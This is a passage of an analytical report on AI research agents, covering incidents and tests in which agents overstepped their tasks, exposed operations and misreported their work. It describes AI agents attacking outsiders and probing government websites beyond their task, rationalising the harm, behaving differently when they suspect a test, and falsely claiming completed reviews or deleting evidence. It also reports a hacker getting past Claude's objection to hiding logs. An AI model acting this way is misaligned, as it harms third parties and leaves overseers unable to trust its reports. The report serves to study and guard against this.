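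The wrongly configured tasks do not explain every case, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It also notes that the models were not the versions available to the public, and that no agent broke out of its isolated test environment, since the internet access was deliberate. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting against real people.

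The agent went beyond its authorised target, because the GitHub project was not part of either network. AISI had neither allowed nor forbidden the agent's methods. But permission to deceive strangers would have failed the second half of the rule on silence, since nobody at AISI could have consented on the maintainer's behalf.

### Searches for public data that became attempted break-ins

The agents in AISI's exercise had instructions to hack something, but records that Transluce and its collaborators published in September 2026 suggest that agents have also tried to break into websites while looking up statistics.

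Their first report, on 23 September, described three attempts in May and June to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, the data provider Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. The agents tried this after failing to get the data by normal means. A second report followed a week later. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more attempts, both basic and apparently unsuccessful.

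The researchers worked from the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Agents had sent requests through both services, which kept copies of them. The researchers did not have access to the agents.

On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that holds data on civil rights in schools. The requests included one simple attempt to bypass the normal filters on the site's database. In the 40 seconds before that attempt, the site received a series of odd inputs whose purpose is unclear. The traffic matches a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research. The question, which does not require hacking, is which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of race-related harassment.

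The Canadian attempt came during a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, on 28 May and 9 June. Of these, 13 (1.4 per cent) carried an attack instead of an ordinary query. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many agents sent the requests.

The US Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases were affected (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). The Canadian government said there was no indication that its systems had been compromised (Reuters, *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026).

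It is less clear who ran the agents. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai", and almost all of these used values that fit the test question. This evidence suggests OpenAI, but a sender can put any tag on a request, and other developers can use the same test. Cable and colleagues see similarities between the tactics in the Canadian attempt and those of agents they have attributed to OpenAI, but they do not confidently attribute the attempt to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's findings. It had separately disclosed that its agents had used public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, and had found no compromise of the Commission's systems.

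Even if the operator were confirmed, the agents' instructions and reasoning would still be missing from the public records. The attempts broke a stated limit if the operator had told the agents to use only normal methods, but they could be cases of drift if it had told them only to find the answer.

The Australian case shows the risk of inferring too much from failed attempts. Cable and colleagues saw no successful attack on the Australian institute in the records they had. But on the day they published their first report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information.

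The firm Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining public evidence. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found that agents had entered staging environments, the test versions of websites. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. The same uncertainty applies to the American and Canadian sites, although the governments' own checks provide some reassurance there.

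Models from companies other than OpenAI have also been involved. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post about agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models. During public benchmark tests, these agents tried to get past registration and anti-bot checks connected with the EPA, the US environmental regulator. The post does not establish that any of the agents succeeded.

### How often models overstep in tests

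*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test in which AISI's researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. Another AI model invented the results of every action, so no real person could be harmed. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts on the assigned target. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated software project.

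| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
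| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to interpret the one before it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 stayed within its task mostly because it encountered or predicted practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overstepped. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have overstepped more often with a higher limit.

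The models' suspicions about the test distort the results in both directions. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and a model may behave worse if it thinks no real people are involved. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of the runs whose full reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues examined. They therefore cannot say how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 is real.

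Low rates can still matter to an operator who runs many agents. The 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 is one run in 300. If that were its true rate and runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attempt in 1,000 runs would be 1 − (299/300)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. A model that scored zero in 300 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 300 runs cover only 100 scenarios, each run three times.

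AISI's analysis of cheating covers a wider range of behaviour, counting any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes as a shortcut, including searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that runs the test. Every model AISI examined attempted this at least sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently do so more often. The automated monitor that found these cases may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher. The rates are not comparable with the 60 per cent for Mythos 5, because they include acts such as looking up an answer, which is far less serious than attacking a stranger.

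These tests all started from tasks that required hacking rather than from intelligence taskings, and the large simulation also started from failure. An agent that only summarises a ministry's publications should therefore overstep much less often.

### Why agents overstep

After the July incident, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quoted experts who disagreed about the cause. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the role of the people who had built the agents and the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasised that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure, which could explain why the agents were not stopped sooner but not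 why they went beyond their task.

Mitchell's explanation fits AISI's exercise, which had open internet access, misconfigured tasks and no instructions about methods. Willison likewise found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The explanation fits the search for school statistics less well, because that task apparently involved no request to hack anything.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly by recreating the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When they also added a section telling it not to attack,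 it continued in 3 of 25.

That result supports both sides. An explicit prohibition stopped 22 attacks that a full description of the facts had not stopped, so AISI's failure to state one in July probably mattered. But an agent that had understood and accepted the limit would have stopped in all 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true share in which the agent continues could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. It might be lower in practice, because an operator would normally put a prohibition in the instructions, but here it was in a summary that contained contradictory statements.

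When asked directly after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet copies that resumed the task kept attacking. Five of the other six models compared showed the same gap between answers and actions, although for some it nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. This comes close to evidence of a knowing breach, but a model that answers a question correctly when asked may not raise it unprompted during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

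The models' arguments were also one-sided, and all the clearly invalid ones that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether he was real, Mythos 5 argued in 34 per cent of its answers that he must be simulated because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking him was part of the solution. In 17 per cent, it argued that he could not be an outsider because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on one, which treats a reason to stop as a reason to continue. In under 1 per cent, it cited his absence from the list of forbidden targets as evidence that he was simulated, although no such list would name a random stranger.

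They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly interprets many of the year's incidents as cases where agents sensed that they were doing something bad and rationalised it. That description does not cover every case, because the agents did not always record a doubt to rationalise. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the simulated attacks on the maintainer included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

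The differences between models are the best evidence that poor instructions do not fully explain why agents exceed their tasks. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 faced the same simulated challenges with the same instructions, yet one tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and the other in 1 per cent. Awareness of the test may explain part of that gap, but the instructions cannot. Poor instructions give a model the opportunity to exceed its task, and its training has a large effect on how often it does.

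An agent told to "find out all you can about this ministry" would have many opportunities to overstep. The goal has no natural end, the officer has ruled out no methods, and the ministry keeps its most interesting information secret. Ordinary research would therefore fail early, and the agents looking for public statistics began to probe for weaknesses at that point. If agents working for intelligence services behave like those in the public cases, an officer should expect some of them to create a false account, send a message or try a password without asking permission.

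## Exposing an operation

An AI agent can expose an operation through a data breach, in which somebody obtains stored information, such as a list of staff, through theft or carelessness. It can also expose an operation when nobody takes anything, because its own activity shows who is interested in what. If an agent spends an afternoon looking up the shipbuilder Norvik, its suppliers and Lena Maric's former employers, anyone who sees the list of visits can guess that somebody is studying Norvik's purchasing, even if every page is public and every visit lawful.

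Outsiders often expose only part of an operation. They may discover it without learning who runs it, or identify who runs it but not its sources. Apart from one espionage campaign, the best evidence comes from safety tests and from cases involving criminals and propagandists, so most conclusions about intelligence services are again inferences.

### Searches that reveal the question

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's web searches disclose when an observer reads them together. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine a company's synthetic private documents with web searches. A second model, acting as the observer, saw only the searches, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained.

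In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocer's online traffic growth in 2020, then runs a different search that includes the figure 15 per cent. The figure is not labelled as the growth rate in any of the searches, but the observer can infer that it is.

With the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the agent, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0 per cent of runs. Training the model only to complete the tasks raised its success rate from 48.7 to 59.3 per cent but also raised leaks to 51.8 per cent, partly because the model searched more. Training that also penalised leaks cut them to 6.5 per cent, with nearly the same success rate. Gurung and colleagues treat the set-up as a stress test because the observer saw every search for a task, with no one else's mixed in.

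The leak rate also depended on which model read the searches. On a sample of 100 tasks, the untrained model leaked in 38 per cent of runs when StepFun-3.5-Flash was the observer and in 52 per cent when Claude Opus 4.7 was. Each observer also judged its own guesses, which may explain part of the gap. If the rest reflects a real difference in ability, a better model could in a few years learn more from logs that reveal little now.

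An observer who can't read an agent's searches can learn a lot from the websites it visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examined what an internet provider could infer from the names of the sites, the order and timing of the visits, and the amount of data transferred. Research agents visited 70 to 140 sites per request, in a burst unlike ordinary human browsing.

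GPT-4o then tried to reconstruct each request from these traces. On 20 test requests, its reconstructions scored an average of 0.77 out of 1 for matching the purpose of the request and 0.74 for the kind of source wanted, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. Another model assigned these scores, which measure similarity, not the share of requests recovered. An internet provider might therefore recognise research into shipyard suppliers without seeing that it concerned Maric. Two other agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use, left less revealing traces.

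Outsiders have also reconstructed a real agent's question. Transluce and its collaborators matched the requests sent to the US Department of Education's website with a test question. Their task was easier than the internet provider's because they could read the requests and the question was already public.

### Unusual activity

The GTG-1002 attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which disguised their purpose for a while. According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic cites that speed as proof that Claude was working autonomously, not as the reason the campaign was detected, so the case is better evidence that persistence leads to detection than that speed does.

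An unusual channel can attract attention too. In July, data transfers through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, alerted AISI to unsanctioned activity by its agents that had started three days earlier. An outsider who saw the same traffic might also have become suspicious. AISI's own discovery was not exposure in the sense used here, because its staff were entitled to know what the agents were doing.

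Working hours can also hint at where an operation is based. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that drafted emails offering paid consultancy work to US state officials and policy analysts, much as a foreign intelligence service might approach them. The senders claimed to represent a firm in Hong Kong. The accounts were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone, so this pattern did not disprove the claim. OpenAI's stronger evidence was that the users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland.

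### Contact with the wrong person

Anyone an agent contacts can report it, and someone contacted by mistake has little reason to stay silent. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), AISI's agent chose its victim, a developer, partly because the developer's email address used a web domain it had already seen in its test system's records.

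Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned that the code was malware. Replies from the agent's two accounts made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code. Demir exposed the attack but not its operator. He did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and AISI discovered the activity through its own alert.

### Records held by providers or left in public

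When an outside company runs the model, the company receives the text of the task so far at each step, which may include the tasking, the search results and the draft report. The best evidence of what can be learned from such records comes from people's conversations with chatbots, and people probably share less than an agent would.

In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on several sites alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen the memes, and the most popular one on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.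 They did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, but the user had exposed the campaign by asking ChatGPT to edit the report.

Other status reports described a much larger effort to harass critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad, with 300 operators in one province alone. Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official used ChatGPT "like a diary". OpenAI matched some of the claims to public activity, including a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian that spread in 2023, but could not prove or disprove all of them. Someone writing to superiors also has a motive to exaggerate.

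A Russian influence operation in Latin America made a similar mistake. Its members used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 firewall devices and kept AI-generated attack plans on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how Amazon's investigators found the server and could see how the attackers worked. The server also held victims' data and passwords without encryption, which made the case a data breach as well.

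The security firm Gambit found another hacker's long conversations with Claude in public view, according to Claims Journal (2026). The conversations described intrusions into Mexican tax, electoral and local government systems, although the electoral institute said it had found no breach. Gambit did not identify the hacker, and doubted that a foreign government was involved.

Ordinary users have also published conversations by accident. Mishcon de Reya's *think before you link* describes more than 200 Claude conversations that reportedly appeared in search results after users created links to share them.

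### Who is harmed

Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts and OpenAI banned the Chinese user, but neither company reported any arrests. Sources and people approached by mistake often face greater risks, because they live where the authorities can reach them, while the operator of an online persona may be in another country.

No public case links a source's arrest to an AI agent's mistake, so the danger to sources is an inference. OpenAI's report suggests that slight suspicion can be enough for an arrest. In it, the Chinese user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China whom the authorities suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

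People who respond to a disguised approach may look guilty even if they didn't know a foreign service was involved. The emails from the supposed Hong Kong firm offered lucrative, confidential, vaguely described work. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone replied, and couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails. But a recipient who asked about the fee would have left a record of discussing money with a front company. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operation in Latin America hired local researchers who apparently "had no idea" whom they were working for. Exposing the operation could damage their reputations even though they had worked in good faith.

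Fabricated reporting adds to the danger. Claude overstated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign, and an agent that similarly overstated its success in recruiting people might record a polite refusal as willingness to cooperate. If the other country's security service obtained that record, it would have false written evidence against an innocent person.

### How a wrong contact endangers a real source

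Suppose an intelligence service has a source, a draughtswoman, in an office that is designing a patrol ship. She has told the service that the propeller tests have moved to March and that a manager blamed a supplier at a meeting. The service asks an AI agent to find someone else who can explain the delay. The agent confuses Tomas Havel, a naval engineer, with his son, who sells yachts. Posing as a consultancy, it offers the son a fee to discuss the March tests and the supplier. The son has never heard of either, so he shows the message to his father, who knows that both facts are secret and reports the message.

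The investigators now look for the source of the leak. Of the 400 people on the project, 12 knew the new date, and 4 of those 12 attended the meeting. Suppose the investigators think there is an 80 per cent chance that the information came from somebody on the project rather than, for example, a hacked computer, and that they initially divide their suspicion equally among everyone who fits.

| What the investigators consider | People who fit | Probability for each |
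|---|---|---|
| Somebody on the project leaked | 400 | 0.2% |
| The message gave the new test date | 12 | 7% |
| It also mentioned the supplier | 4 | 20% |

The draughtswoman is one of the four. If the investigators then discover that she has unexplained savings, which they consider ten times as likely for a source as for anyone else, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is a source from 20 to 71 per cent. An innocent colleague with unexplained savings would come under the same suspicion.

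These figures are illustrative, but an agent can endanger a source in this way without naming her or even knowing that she exists. The service can end the operation that day, but the investigators still have the message. The right Havel might also have reported the approach, though he might have had some reason to reply.

An agent deciding whether to ask before it contacts someone must therefore consider how a mistake could harm other people as well as its operator. An operator might recover its own losses with 1,000 hours of work, but that work would not get the draughtswoman out of prison.

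### When exposure does good

Exposure is a failure for the operator, but it can protect other people. In the ten days after it detected GTG-1002, Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The Chinese user's records described operators who posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI's report could help that dissident recognise the warning as fake. Courts can act against an unlawful operation only if somebody brings it to their attention.

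The objection is sound for abusive operations, but it does not mean that every operation should be public. An operation can be kept secret from its target and still be disclosed to those entitled to oversee it, such as a supervisor, an inspector, a court or a legislative committee. The rules on human sources already allow for this. For example, when the US President waives the ban on using a journalist as a source, the rules require notice to Congress's intelligence committees but not to the public.

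An agent that conceals its actions from its overseers has failed them even if the target never notices. The hacker in the Mexican case claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward, but told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude objected that in legitimate work of this kind "you don't need to hide your actions" and must document them. The hacker later got past its objections with detailed instructions.

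Model providers cannot replace official oversight. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, and the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT had refused to help plan it. A provider may also be unable to tell a lawful operation from an abusive one, so it could expose lawful operations as well.

Overseers need a full record of what an agent did, but such a record can endanger sources. In the Havel example, an inspector could use a log of the agent's searches to see where it confused the father with the son. If the log also contained the draughtswoman's reports, anyone who stole it might be able to identify her without the investigators' calculations.

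## Checking what an agent reports

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the agent's report. The log of an agent's searches and commands is such evidence, because the surrounding software writes it. This is a good reason to keep the log, even though a stolen copy could endanger sources. If an agent is profiling Lena Maric, the buyer at the shipbuilder Norvik, the log can show whether it opened the company register, but not whether the register is accurate or whether the entry gives an intelligence service any reason to approach her.

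### Four questions about a source

Anyone who follows up a citation in an agent's report needs to check whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, whether it is reliable, and whether the report's conclusion follows from it. A citation can pass one of these checks and still fail a later one.

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists, but a real source may not support the claim attached to it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations by agents working on biomedical research questions. The agents had invented only 0.7 per cent of them, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support their claims. A program that only confirmed that each source existed would have caught about 35 bad citations and missed several hundred. The rate of invention was higher in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026),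 where commercial models and research agents made up 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses they cited.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, includes a case in which an agent cited a real source that contradicted its claim. The agent wrote that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the authority's page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price of a company takeover but cited a web page that an internet archive had no record of. A missing source therefore leaves a claim unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is false.

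A source can also contain the claim and be wrong. Mulligan warns that human sources may be fabricating intelligence with AI, and an agent could quote one of them accurately. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that misleading documents can lead research agents to false conclusions. It includes instructions that require a checking model to search the web for a document's specific numbers, dates and named studies. The model must not reject a document just because the subject is unfamiliar, and it must distrust the document's web address, since a forger can make one look plausible. This method will be less useful for secrets, which leave few public traces.

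Finally, suppose a reliable newspaper reports that Maric has sold her flat, and the agent concludes that she needs money. The article exists, reports the sale and is correct, but she may have sold the flat to buy a larger one.

### What the US standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for finished analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or professional method, which cover the quality of sources, uncertainty, the separation of evidence from judgement, alternative explanations, relevance to the reader, logical argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and visual material.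 ODNI last amended the directive in 2023.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (January 2015), requires analysts to add a numbered note whenever a judgement depends on a source. The note must give the originator, date, classification and an identifier precise enough to find the source again. The note or the main text must also describe anything that affects the source's credibility, such as possible bias or deception. The directive covers only designated types of analysis that an agency sends to outside readers, so a profile that an AI agent drafts for a case officer in the same agency may not be covered.

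An agent can meet part of each requirement mechanically.

| Requirement | What software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cite each source that a judgement depends on (206) | Confirm that every field is complete and the source opens | Whether the source supports the judgement |
| Cite the most original usable source (206) | Follow links and attributions back | Whether the trail ends at the real origin |
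| Keep a record of changeable sources for at least a year (206) | Save a dated copy when the agent reads the page | Which other material to keep |
| Use set terms for likelihood (203) | Detect words outside the approved list | Whether a "likely" event really has a 55 to 80 per cent chance |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements (203) | Confirm that every sentence has a label | Whether the label is right |
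| Assess alternatives and acknowledge contrary information (203) | Confirm that the report has such a passage | Whether it includes the strongest alternative |

An agent could do everything in the middle column and still report a speech that Maric never gave, citing an unrelated article in a complete and correctly formatted note.

In December 2024 ODNI substantially updated its 2017 standard for publicly and commercially available information. The new version covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which quotes the standard at length, says analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust its output. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data, where they are held and any changes to them. By the same logic, when an agent passes on a fact from a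 document, the citation should name the document as well as the agent, because readers need to check the document.

### One invented finding, step by step

Suppose the agent writes: "Maric announced at a trade fair in June that Norvik will replace its propeller supplier. The company register confirms her position, so she knows the firm's purchasing plans." It cites an article in a trade magazine.

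A checker starts by splitting the passage into separate claims, because a single verdict on the whole would mix true statements with false ones. The checker then attaches provenance to each claim, the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. In this case, the agent opened the article at step 9, and the speech first appears in a summary it wrote at step 14.

The checker then reopens the article, preferably in a copy saved during the run, because the live page may have changed and visiting it could alert the magazine that someone has returned to it. The article lists Norvik among the exhibitors but mentions neither Maric nor propellers. The tool log shows that the agent's request to the company register returned an error and that the agent never tried again.

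The next step is to check the claim against an independent source. Two news sites that reprint the same press release count as one source. The fair's programme, for example, lists all the speakers, and none is from Norvik. A fixture list would have shown just as quickly that the football match in the West Midlands Police report never took place.

| Claim | What the checker found | Status |
|---|---|---|
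| Norvik was at the fair | The article lists it as an exhibitor | Confirmed |
| Maric spoke there | Neither the article nor the programme mentions her | Unconfirmed, probably false |
| She announced a change of supplier | No record mentions it | Unconfirmed |
| The register confirms her position | The register never loaded | False |
| She knows the purchasing plans | The argument depends on the speech | Not established |

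Some of this may still be true. Norvik's website lists Maric as a buyer, and a buyer probably does know what her firm plans to buy. The report should cite her job title as the reason for that claim and mark the rest as unconfirmed instead of deleting it, so that the next analyst doesn't find the article and make the same mistake.

Sources are harder to trace when several agents pass material to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced sourcing errors through three such research systems and sorted them into four types: statements that no source supports, reliance on material that arrived without a citation, output without citations, and citations that cover only part of a statement. In the two systems with stronger models, hallucination was the main problem for some subordinate agents, while the orchestrator, which directs the others, mostly made citation errors. Someone who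 examined only the final report could not tell which agent to fix.

### Comparing the report with the log

Agents often misreport their own work even when their tools work properly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, even though all the files fitted into the model's working memory and reading a single distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times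 as often as agents that had opened every file.

The models misled readers in different ways. When a review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed it was complete 10 per cent of the time and said nothing about the gap 66 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim 59 per cent of the time but was never silent. A checker that looked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 much better, although its reports were misleading more often.

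The log has to be kept where the agent can't change it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where planted code could run when an agent loaded what looked like an ordinary software module. The code ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned a security problem in only 13 of them. Some agents falsely reported that the code hadn't run, and some deleted or overwrote the file it had left behind. The researchers could establish what had happened only because they kept a separate history of the file system.

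An agent can report an action honestly but draw too broad a conclusion from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a 19-millisecond test of part of a plugin against a stand-in program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung at the next attempt. Anyone checking the log would find that the test had run and passed.

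A program can easily match a claim to a log if the claim names an exact file or command. Vaguer claims need a person or another model to check them, and the model may accept claims that the log doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and used a model to judge claims that simple rules couldn't match. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Of the 63 claims that they found unsupported, the model had accepted 37, or 59 per cent. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts. This sample left out the easier claims, so the model might do better overall. An operator could avoid much of the problem by making agents name the exact record behind each statement.

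### How well automated checkers perform

Checking facts in a long research report is harder than checking whether an agent opened a file. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several automated checkers on claims from AI-written reports, including claims the researchers had deliberately falsified. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's published accuracy, precision and recall. "Unsupported" includes claims on which the evidence is inconclusive.

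| Checker | Overall accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | about 23% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 20% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which checker to use. GPT-Researcher scores well above VeriScore on accuracy but lets through more than three times as many unsupported claims, because it accepts nearly everything. VeriScore rejects most claims, supported or not, so a service that used it would waste a lot of time reviewing sound ones. Even the best checker passed about one unsupported claim in five.

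Good checking also costs money. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report of 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost of the report to about $42, but accuracy fell to 76.3 per cent.

Huang and colleagues tested human experts by hiding claims with known answers among the rest. Experts working alone in their own fields judged 60.8 per cent of these correctly. After three rounds of reviewing agents' verdicts and evidence, they judged 90.9 per cent correctly. An intelligence service could test its automated checker in the same way, by planting false claims. If it planted 20, a checker that misses 10 per cent would pass about two, and one that misses 60 per cent would pass about twelve. The planted claims should resemble the writing agent's real mistakes, since a checker that catches crude errors may still miss plausible ones.

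An agent that guessed less would leave less to check. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. If a wrong answer loses 100 points, a model gains by answering only when it is more than about 99 per cent sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining lets developers directly control the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

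An agent that declines to answer some questions can still get many of the others wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions, and 54 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. An agent that reports nothing when unsure may also omit a true and important lead. Under ODNI's Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an agent should report a doubtful lead and label it as doubtful.

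### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

If 5 per cent of an agent's claims are false and a checker misses 10 per cent of those, 0.5 per cent of all claims are false and undetected, or one in a report of 200 claims. But the checker may be the same model as the agent, or may have been trained on much of the same text, and so may fail to flag the same fabrications. If it misses 60 per cent of the false claims, 3 per cent of all claims are false and undetected, or six in the same report.

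The difference depends on how far the two models' errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept a claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

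If two models have error rates of 5 and 10 per cent and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. That figure can't exceed 5 per cent, which it reaches if the second model makes every mistake the first one does. In the table, the first model is the writer and the second is the checker.

| Correlation of errors | Share of the writer's false claims that the checker misses | False claims that pass in a report of 200 |
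|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 1 |
| 0.26 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 0.36 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 100% | 10 |

The two middle values are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, which reads a model's verdict from its internal activity. The average was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. A checker that misses only a tenth of false claims in general could therefore realistically miss about half of the writer's inventions. The table is only a rough guide, because the models in the experiment judged fixed claims and had much higher error rates. Their errors might also coincide more if one judged what another had written.

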